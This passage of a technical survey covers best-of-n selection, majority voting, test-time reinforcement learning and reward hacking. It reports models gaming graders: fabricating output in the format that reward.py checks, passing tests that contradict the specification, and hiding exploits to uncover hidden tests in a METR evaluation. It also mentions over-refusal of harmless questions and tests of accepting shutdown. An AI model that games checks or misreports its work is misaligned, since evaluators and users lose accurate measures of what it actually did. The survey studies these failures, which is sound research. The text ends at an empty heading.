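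| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same number of solutions | The verifier matched voting with a quarter of the solutions |
| Same total computation, small budgets | Voting was better |
| Computation the verifier needed to match voting | 8 times as much |
| Computation the verifier needed to beat voting's best result by 3.8% | 128 times as much |

Voting levelled off at around 128 solutions, so beyond that point only the verifier could benefit from a larger budget. The verifier helped most on the hardest problems, with relative improvements of up to 30%. This matches the swapped example, where the right answer is in the minority. Singhi and colleagues found that the best way to divide a verifier's budget is to increase the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks.

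Rakhsha and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with three answering models, two reward models and five tasks, at n = 128. The reward models, ArmoRM and GRM, score a finished answer in one pass, which takes far less compute than having a model write out a check of the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with standard errors of about one percentage point.

| Model, reward model | Task | Voting | Best-of-128 | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
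|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | MATH500 | 66.40 | 63.95 | 67.45 | 69.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | Chemistry | 52.50 | 49.00 | 53.10 | 56.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | Multiple-choice mathematics | 65.60 | 66.10 | 64.35 | 69.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | GSM8K | 80.40 | 80.95 | 81.25 | 82.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | CommonsenseQA | 76.20 | 77.70 | 54.90 | 77.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | MATH500 | 60.65 | 51.55 | 62.90 | 62.90 |
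| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | MATH500 | 52.90 | 54.95 | 56.15 | 57.45 |

Neither voting nor reranking is consistently better. On MATH500, voting was more accurate in five of the six combinations of model and reward model, by up to 9 points. The exception was Gemma with GRM, where reranking led by 2 points. With Qwen and GRM, reranking also led on three other tasks, but by margins close to the standard error. Voting on the winners of small groups beat plain reranking in 25 of the 30 settings overall.

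Weighted voting did better than both majority voting and reranking on several tasks, but it lost more than 20 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One possible cause is negative scores, which make each additional vote count against an answer.

Reranking clearly beats majority voting when its score contains information that the votes lack. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a given answer. This model scores a solution by how probable its reasoning is given its answer, so the score is low when the two don't fit together. On Countdown, a puzzle in which four given numbers must be combined to reach a target, selecting by this score was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting.

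Countdown suits this method unusually well. The answer is an arithmetic expression, which shows much more of the solution than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. Several expressions can be right, which may split the votes for correct answers. A few lines of code can check an expression exactly, so Countdown doesn't need a learned verifier.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) cites reports that selecting answers with external or trained reward models often fails to beat majority voting, but also one in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained to verify its own answers did beat it.

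### Errors that voters share

Voting cancels only errors that differ from sample to sample. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula for N voters who are each right with probability p and whose correctness has an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of the share of voters who are right is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

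With ρ = 0.2, 100 voters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and adding more voters cannot raise that number above 5.

Errors from different models are not necessarily independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same questions. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. Shared errors probably don't fully explain why the vote did worse than the best model, since the vote also weighted the weaker models' answers as heavily as the strongest model's.

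In many open-ended tasks, agreement among samples is the wrong thing to select for, even if a program can measure it perfectly. The most typical of 64 poems is seldom the best, and advice that appears in most samples may just be the most familiar.

### Training a model on its own votes

Test-time reinforcement learning goes beyond selecting the majority answer to each question. It treats that answer as correct and trains the model to give it more often, with no human labels. *TRUER* (2026) explains why this can work even when the vote is often wrong. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 15% of samples, the right answer in 10%, and scattered wrong answers in the other 75%. The vote picks the 15% answer. Training correctly gives no reward to the scattered 75%, so three quarters of the rewards are accurate, although every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

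When a model is trained on its own majority votes, a wrong majority answer appears more often in the next round of samples, so its majority grows. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and reports that wrong majorities become sharply more common on harder questions. *From the Inside Out* (2026) calls the result consistency reward hacking. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its samples came to agree with each other much faster when it learned from votes than when it learned from the true answers.

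The clearest collapse is in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 2025 problems from the same competition. Nearly all its majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the share of samples that agreed with the majority approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. Drawing more samples per question makes the vote less random, but it doesn't correct the vote when the model's most common answer is wrong.

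On any one question, a model that has collapsed onto its original majority answer is no further from the base distribution than the result of a very large majority vote. But voting leaves the model unchanged, so a verifier could still find the right answer among the minority samples. After the collapse, the model no longer produces that answer, so even a better verifier couldn't select it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure.

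Some methods train a verifier to filter the majority answers, but a verifier trained on high-agreement answers can learn the majority's mistakes. *TRUER* instead trains a model to correct the rewards, using separate problems with known answers and focusing on cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. The correcting model stays fixed while the answering model learns, so popular errors in the new votes can't change it.

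## Longer reasoning as optimization toward what a grader accepts

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and these can contain many abandoned attempts. If the model abandons the attempts it expects a grader to reject, it is selecting among attempts even though no program compares them. Longer reasoning then optimizes against a proxy score, which is the model's own guess about whether the grader will accept an attempt.

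### The argument step by step

1. While it reasons, a model generates candidate answers and discards some of them.
2. It keeps the candidate that it expects a grader, a test suite or a user to accept.
3. That candidate can differ from what the user wants.
4. Therefore, longer reasoning can select more strongly for answers that a grader accepts and the user does not want.

There is clear evidence that a model can generate and test candidates within a single answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers around it for primality, and multiplied sequences of six primes until one matched.

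Ren and colleagues call this "solution hacking" because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so six primes with the right product must be the correct answer, and a user who only wanted the primes has them. Whether searching inside a chain of reasoning is a problem therefore depends on what the model searches for.

The second step is harder to establish because nobody can read a model's criterion directly, though some transcripts make it fairly visible. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a folder of small tasks and told them that a program called reward.py would later check the results. One task file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, opened reward.py, and saw that it checked only whether each answer had the right format. The model then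 made up a summary of the missing article in that format. Ren and colleagues quote another transcript, in which a model that has run out of ideas writes "I will bet on a small solution I missed". This bet makes sense if a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one.

Evidence for the third step comes from tasks where the grader's criteria clearly conflict with the user's request. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the unit tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the description implies that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. A program can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat. One prompt asked the model to implement the function according to the specification and not to modify the tests, but did not ask it to pass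 them. GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models, still passed more than 85% of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, monitored the written reasoning of models in its own tests. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes the reward hacking it found to misalignment rather than misunderstanding, because it concluded that the systems knew they were cheating. Some reward hacking may be misunderstanding, since a model could reasonably read failing tests as a sign that the user wants them to pass.

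The fourth step holds only under certain conditions, which a toy model can show. It treats rounds of reasoning like the samples of a program that keeps sampling until a verifier accepts. Each round produces an honest solution with probability h and a shortcut that the grader would accept with probability s. After k rounds, the probability that it has settled on a shortcut is

$$\frac{s}{h+s}\left(1-(1-h-s)^k\right)$$

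The table uses s = 5%.

| Rounds of reasoning | Moderate task (h = 30%) | Hard task (h = 1%) | Impossible task (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 13% | 22% | 23% |
| 20 | 14% | 59% | 64% |
| 100 | 14% | 83% | 99% |

Further rounds add few shortcuts on the moderate task, because an honest solution usually turns up first, but they can add only shortcuts on the impossible task. Real rounds of reasoning are not independent, since the model reads its earlier attempts, but the pattern still leads to a testable prediction that gaming should increase with effort mainly on tasks the model can rarely solve honestly.

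### Reasons to expect the opposite

The model may discard a candidate because it is wrong or because the grader would reject it. On a typical mathematics question, the grader accepts the right answer, so both criteria select the same candidate and longer reasoning helps. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks when they reasoned for longer. This fits the argument, which predicts no harm on tasks where the grader is right, but it can't show which criterion the models used.

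Longer reasoning also gives a model more room to work out what the user meant. In the toy model, if the model recognizes a shortcut as unwanted and rejects it with probability v, s becomes s(1 − v). If longer reasoning raises v from 0 to 80%, s falls from 5% to 1%, and the eventual share of shortcuts on the hard task falls from 83% to 50%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that more reasoning may lead models to reconsider if they exploit flaws on impulse, but should make exploitation more common if exploitation depends on reasoning.

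Zhong and colleagues found that how often models cheated depended heavily on the prompt. Their strictest prompt told the model to evaluate the tests critically, to stop if they contradicted the description, and not to write code just to pass them. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory coding tasks was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under this one, and o3's fell to 33%. Reasoning effort was the same throughout, so the clearer instructions changed what the models used their reasoning for.

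Third, a shortcut may need less reasoning than an honest solution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector on this idea. They trained small Qwen models on mathematics and coding problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a chain of reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer at once, and records the average reward R̂ at each point. The TRACE score is the area under that curve:

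$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[\hat R \mid \text{first fraction } t \text{ of the reasoning}\right] dt$$

Suppose one response could earn an average reward of 0.9 after a tenth of its reasoning, and another only in the last tenth. If both earn nothing before that, their scores are 0.81 and 0.09. In the experiments, the score rose sharply once a model began to use a loophole and stayed flat for models trained without one. Reasoning length did not distinguish the two groups. One model that used a loophole wrote a plausible derivation, reached a wrong intermediate result, and switched to the leaked answer at the end.

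An early answer can also mean that the problem is easy. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), which measures how soon a model settles on its own final answer, treats early commitment as a reason for suspicion, not proof.

This third objection does not refute the argument, because using a known shortcut and finding a new one are different tasks. A model needs little reasoning to copy an answer from its prompt, but it may need a great deal to read a test program, notice what the program fails to check, and write code that exploits the gap. The objection does mean that a long chain of reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model could have given at the start, rather than a long search.

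### What differs from best-of-n

The number n limits how strongly best-of-n can select, but reasoning has no such limit. A budget of 16,000 tokens could hold fifty rejected candidates or one candidate with a long explanation, and no formula converts tokens into selection pressure. Experimenters also only partly control the token count. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the reasoning budget they requested and the length of the reasoning they got.

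For short answers, a researcher could measure how often a model gives each answer with and without reasoning, then compute the KL divergence between the two distributions. The result would include both the helpful and harmful effects of reasoning. If reasoning raised the probability of an exploit from 1% to 76%, the KL divergence would be 2.95 nats, about the same as for best-of-51 sampling.

A reasoning model answering a user may face no grader, and what it treats as acceptable comes largely from training. Longer reasoning may then only give the model more opportunity to follow a habit it already has.

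Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the effect of training by comparing four pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model exploited flaws more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in coding settings, which resemble much of the training, and 43% in the others. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%.

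These comparisons do not fully separate the effect of training from that of reasoning length. In three of the four pairs, the earlier model did not reason, so training and length changed together. Only the OLMo pair began with a model that already wrote out its reasoning, and that pair showed the smallest increase, 32%. That figure may underestimate the effect of training, because the earlier OLMo model had learned from the outputs of two models trained with reinforcement learning and may have picked up their behavior.

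Training on a flawed verifier can produce such habits without any intention on the developer's part. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses that it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The model's true accuracy is then p(1 − q). Writing dots for rates of change during training, accuracy falls whenever

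$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more responses. If acceptance rises from 50% to 70% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, accuracy falls from 45% to 42%, even though the reward rises by 20 points. Moya and colleagues give an example from tasks that require inferring a rule from labeled examples. After training, models often skipped the rule and listed each example's label, which the verifier accepted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes this from tampering with the test environment, because the model only exploits an assumption built into the check.

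### Experiments that vary the amount of reasoning

The most direct test of the argument is to give the same model the same tasks with different amounts of reasoning and count the exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this in eight settings. In one, a customer service model could withhold a feedback link from angry customers, and in another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two others used coding problems in which one unit test was wrong. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. For the OpenAI models and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the built-in low and high settings.

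All six models exploited flaws more often at high effort than at low effort. The error bars overlapped for three of them, and the researchers call the effect weakly positive. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, all six would show an increase one time in 64. The models are not fully independent, since several come from the same company and all faced the same eight settings, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

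The results for individual settings were less consistent, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation. With more effort, the Claude models recorded invalid sales less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. With reasoning switched off, the two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often as at any other effort level. They exploited flaws less often with a little reasoning than with none, and somewhat more often again with a lot of reasoning. Both hypotheses could be right over different ranges if brief reflection stops impulsive exploits and long reasoning finds deliberate ones. The experiment wasn't designed to show that, and switching reasoning off may change a model's behaviour in other ways.

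Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length across a wider range of tasks, but most of these tasks have no grader to exploit. In the simplest, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. In their controlled setup, they asked for a particular reasoning budget. In their natural setup, they set no budget, sampled five responses to each question, and ranked them by length.

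| Model | Measure | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy at counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | The same with five distractors, natural setup | 70% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Answers that accept being switched off | 60% | 47% |
| o3 | Answers that accept being switched off | 72% | 76% |

The decline for DeepSeek R1 appeared only in the natural setup, where a model may write more because it is already confused. The controlled setup avoids this problem, and Claude Opus 4 still lost accuracy on the counting tasks there.

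On the safety tests about being switched off, only Claude Sonnet 4 showed a consistent decline. Most of the other safety tests gave flat or noisy results for all models.

These experiments show that longer reasoning can make answers worse even when there is nothing to game, so a fall in accuracy with longer reasoning is not enough to support the argument about graders. The experiment that comes closest to that argument used questions that resemble famous puzzles. One question states the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 got worse at such questions as they reasoned for longer. They often began by identifying the famous puzzle and then applied its elaborate solution. This resembles the third step of the argument, because the models pursued the answer such questions usually require instead of the one the user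 had asked for.

Zhong and colleagues ran each reasoning model at a single setting, either medium effort or a budget of 4,096 tokens, so their benchmark doesn't measure the effect of reasoning effort. When they let models submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on contradictory software tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%. The toy model also predicts that more attempts increase both cheating and honest successes, but here the models got feedback on the tests as well as extra attempts.

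Letting the model report that a task was flawed and stop changed cheating rates more than the number of attempts did. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the same tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

### Studies that compare tasks or models

Other studies hold effort fixed, or leave it to the model, and compare tasks of different difficulty. The toy model predicts more gaming on harder tasks, and most of the evidence supports this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) put deliberate loopholes into three games, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, exploitation rose steadily with difficulty. Ren and colleagues classed as hacked 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% of those to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set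 of very hard expert-written questions.

Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a software task when the original was easier. The two findings are consistent if difficulty can affect either h or s. Making a game harder lowers the chance of winning honestly but leaves the loophole just as easy to use. In an impossible task, the chance of honest success is already zero, so a harder original only makes the shortcut harder to find. As Zhong and colleagues point out, the model has to understand the code before it can cheat.

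The figures from Ren and colleagues come from an automatic detector, which they checked against expert labels for 300 solutions. Experts labeled 35.2% of the solutions as hacked and the detector 32.4%, which is why Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. But the detector found only 61% of the solutions that experts labeled as hacked, which means that about a third of the solutions it flagged were clean according to the experts. The missed hacks and false positives nearly cancel in this sample but may not cancel elsewhere.

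Ren and colleagues also tested an instruction that discourages shortcuts and allows the model to give no answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. The instruction removed most of the shortcuts, which accounted for 7.3 of the 13.3 points lost, but it also substantially reduced sound solutions, which accounted for the other 6.

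Differences between models are larger than any effect of reasoning effort so far. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. The cheating probability was 78% for Grok, 75% each for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The models differ in training, ability and reasoning habits, so the ranking can't isolate any one cause, but it suggests that a developer's training choices can matter more than how long a model reasons.

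### How gaming distorted a capability measurement

Gaming at test time also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The evaluation was meant to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run without stopping, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

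METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

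| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a suite contains ten tasks that would each take a person 30 hours, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops the four cheating attempts. The estimated horizon is therefore below, above or exactly 30 hours, respectively.

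Each treatment has a bias. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding cheating attempts leaves mostly easier tasks if models cheat mainly on the ones they find hard. Discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

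METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that would take about a year and a half to produce if the figure doubled every four months, as METR's earlier results showed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks.

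The evaluation compared ways of counting cheating, not levels of reasoning effort, so it does not show that longer reasoning caused the cheating. METR also notes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the cheating rate, as Zhong and colleagues found.

In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Their update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A staff member's judgment is harder to exploit than a test script, which may explain the poor result. A simpler possible explanation is that models have had much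 less reinforcement learning on tasks that call for judgment, since this training works best when a program can check the answer.

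## Test-time selection on top of a model already trained on a proxy

Developers usually train chat models on human preferences, so best-of-n rarely starts from a model without that training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that best-of-n works on top of a model trained by reinforcement learning or directly on preference pairs. How far training and selection together move the answers depends on whether they push in the same direction.

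### Selecting twice with the same score

Suppose eight AI agents work on the same task separately. Each samples 16 answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A program then uses the same reward model to pick the best of the eight returned answers. The result is the best of all 128 answers, because the overall winner must also have won its own group of 16. A best-of-16 answer falls below percentile u of the original score distribution with probability u¹⁶, so all eight do with probability (u¹⁶)⁸, or u¹²⁸. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same rule, that best-of-n from a best-of-n distribution equals best-of-n² from the original one.

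| What the KL divergence compares | Nats |
|---|---|
| One agent's answer with the base model | 1.84 |
| The final answer with one agent's answers | 1.20 |
| Sum of these two | 3.04 |
| The final answer with the base model | 3.86 |

The sum is too small because KL divergences over successive steps don't simply add. If p is the base distribution, q the distribution after the first step and r the final one, then

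$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) + \mathbb{E}_{r}\!\left[\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The last term averages log(q/p) over the final answers, whereas KL(q‖p) averages it over the answers after the first step. The second selection favours the answers that the first one made most probable, so the term is 2.66 nats here, while KL(q‖p) is 1.84.

The gap can be much larger when the first step is training. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed and reinforcement learning has produced the ideal exponential tilt at a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original model, the level at which true quality typically began to fall in OpenAI's experiments. This tilt raises the average score by √20, or 4.47, standard deviations, and best-of-16 with the same reward model adds another 1.77. The resulting KL divergence is 1.84 nats from the trained model, but 10 + 1.84 + 4.47 × 1.77, or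 19.7 nats, from the original model.

In practice, reinforcement learning also changes features of the text unrelated to the score, so the extra term is probably smaller. A developer who still has the original model can measure the term by averaging ln(q/p) over the selected answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the review, notes that the KL divergence of best-of-n can be measured from any model. A reported figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model it was measured from.

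If the second selection uses a score unrelated to the first, the two divergences add, and the eight agents' final answer is 3.04 nats from the base model. If the second score opposes the first, the total divergence from the base model can be close to zero. For example, if a model gives answers A and B equally often and training raises A to 75%, best-of-2 with a score that prefers B lowers A to 56%. The two steps have divergences of 0.13 and 0.08 nats, but the final distribution is only 0.008 nats from the original.

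Training can also reduce the variety of answers to select from. Nakano and colleagues gave this as one possible reason why adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n helped little. The other was that both methods optimized the same easily exploited reward model. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes a related problem, in which best-of-n does worse at large n after reinforcement learning with an automatic verifier.

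Reduced variety can cause such a decline even if the score is perfect. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 3% of attempts, and training concentrates it on another approach that works 0.1% of the time. The chance that 64 samples include a correct solution falls from 86% to 6%. Training may still have been worthwhile for users who take one sample, if it made the model more reliable on other problems.

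### What an independent score catches

Suppose a reward model overrates answers with a certain flaw, and training against it raises the share of a model's answers with that flaw from 1% to 30%. The table shows how often best-of-16 returns a flawed answer.

| Score used for selection | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model from training | 15% | 99.7% |
| A different score that ignores the flaw | 1% | 30% |
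| A different score that ranks flawed answers last | Almost never | Almost never |
| A different score with the same weakness | 15% | 99.7% |

If a model learned a flaw in training, selecting among its answers with a score that ignores the flaw won't make it worse, but won't remove it either. Selection can remove the flaw if the score penalizes it and the model still gives some answers without it.

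*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes an error that a second reward model caught. Models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while one not used in training penalized them. The researchers used the second reward model only for evaluation. Using it to select among samples would help only if the trained model still answered sometimes. If the trained model refused 99% of the time, 16 samples would include an answer in only 15% of cases.

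A second score catches fewer of the first score's errors when the two have more in common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes splitting human comparisons in half, training a separate reward model on each half, then training language models against one reward model and evaluating them with the other. It cautions that both reward models might fail in the same ways. The second model can reveal errors that come from the particular comparisons in the first half, but not a preference for confident or flattering answers that the labelers shared, because both halves contain it. A unit test, a calculation or a source check isn't trained on the labelers' choices, so it may catch errors that both reward models miss.

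Developers may reuse the same score partly because of cost. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, organizations typically train only one reward model per domain. A second reward model also stops being an independent check once a program selects outputs with it, because the winner's curse then inflates its scores too. Nakano and colleagues trained a separate reward model on a different part of their data to measure results. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n, but they recommended it only for cases without reinforcement learning against a reward model.

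### Training a model to imitate its own best answers

Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that a single sample resembles the winner of best-of-n, which avoids drawing n samples for every question. The simplest version draws n answers to each training prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model to produce it. Gui and colleagues found that this improved their model only marginally.

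The paper's own method, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring answer. Exact best-of-n raises the log-probability of the winner relative to the loser by an average of (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), which is about 18 nats for n = 8, and BoNBoN trains the model toward this value. A model can reach this target while making both answers less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. In practice, training on this target alone moved probability to very long answers, and adding a small amount of direct training on the winners prevented this. But the same reward model ranked the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment could not detect overoptimization.

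Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, turned n into a setting in the training formula. A simplified form of their objective is

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln F(y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

where π is the model in training and F(y) is the share of the original model's answers that score below y. They estimated F from 200 samples per prompt in their summarization test. Raising n then requires no further samples, so computation no longer limits how strong a selection the model learns to imitate.

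They distilled best-of-100 sampling into a model that summarizes Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a larger one for evaluation. Actual best-of-100 sampling scored highest, and the distilled model came closest to it. The distilled model beat ordinary reinforcement learning at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones. Because a separate reward model did the evaluation, this is stronger evidence than a higher score from the training reward model would be, although both reward models came from the Pythia family and could share errors.

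Sessa and colleagues repeat the distillation. They train the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a reference copy of itself, move the copy toward the improved model, and train again. If each round worked perfectly, ten rounds would equal best-of-1,024. In a summarization test, distilling once with n = 4, 8 or 16 soon stopped raising the proxy score, while repeated distillation kept raising it.

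Sessa and colleagues say an advantage of their distillation method is that n doesn't have to be chosen in advance. But the number of rounds then determines how strongly the model is optimized for the proxy, as n otherwise would, and a rising proxy score can't show when to stop. Google used the method for Gemma 1.1, an open model whose 7-billion-parameter version outperformed a similar Mistral model in safety and instruction following. These results show that distillation can produce a good model, but not how many more rounds would have harmed it.

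A developer who uses best-of-16 at test time can choose a different n for each question, replace the reward model or turn selection off. After distillation, the reward model's preferences are part of the weights and affect every sample, so the developer has to go back to earlier weights or retrain to remove them. Later selection also compounds with what the model has learned. If a model has perfectly learned best-of-16, applying best-of-16 again with the same score is equivalent to best-of-256 from the original model. The KL divergence from the original model is then 4.55 nats, but only 1.84 nats when measured from the distilled model.

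### Training a model for the selection that will follow

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score of a model's answers, but best-of-n needs at least one excellent answer among n. Nakano and colleagues suggested changing the training objective to suit best-of-n, and *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did so.

1. Convert the reward model's score to a percentile u among 100 answers from the original model to the same prompt.
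2. Transform the percentile, for example to e^(10u) for a system that will use best-of-4.
3. Run reinforcement learning on the transformed score, with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model.

After this transformation, a median answer earns less than 1% of the best answer's reward. Training therefore favors producing occasional outstanding answers over improving mediocre ones, which best-of-4 would mostly discard.

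Balashankar and colleagues compared trained models with the original model, using best-of-4 sampling for both. Their method's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best earlier method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization. The judge was a larger model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. Transformations designed for n = 2 and n = 4 also beat the earlier methods at n = 32, so training did not require knowing n exactly.

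This approach does not limit the combined pressure from training and selection. Its KL penalty compares the trained model with the original before selection, so it does not penalize the shift from best-of-4. The transformation also puts most of the reward at the top of the proxy ranking, where errors can matter most. The separate judge showed real gains at the settings tested, but neither the penalty nor the transformation protects against a proxy score that fails among the highest-ranked answers.

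Training can instead base the reward on the true outcome of the selection. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) use a verifier to choose among n answers but reward the model according to whether the chosen answer is correct. A wrong answer that the verifier chooses then gets no reward, so the model can learn to produce sets of answers from which an imperfect verifier tends to choose a correct one. This requires known answers or reliable tests during training.

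They also developed a version for cases where the verifier is always right. It concentrates on hard problems because a small improvement matters more there. With 32 attempts, raising the success rate of a single attempt from 1% to 2% increases the chance of at least one success from 28% to 48%, while raising it from 50% to 51% barely changes that chance.

| Gemma 2B on the MATH benchmark | Before | After |
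|---|---|---|
| At least one of 32 answers correct | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Verifier's choice among 32 correct | 26.8% | 30.8% |

The verifier found a correct answer about 45% of the time when one was available, before and after. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a larger supply of correct answers rather than from better selection.

*The Best of N Worlds* proposes optimizing the expected best score among k samples and reports that this works on coding tasks. It finds that a graded reward is crucial, which reintroduces the risk of giving partial credit to solutions that only look close to correct.

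### Selection that nobody counts

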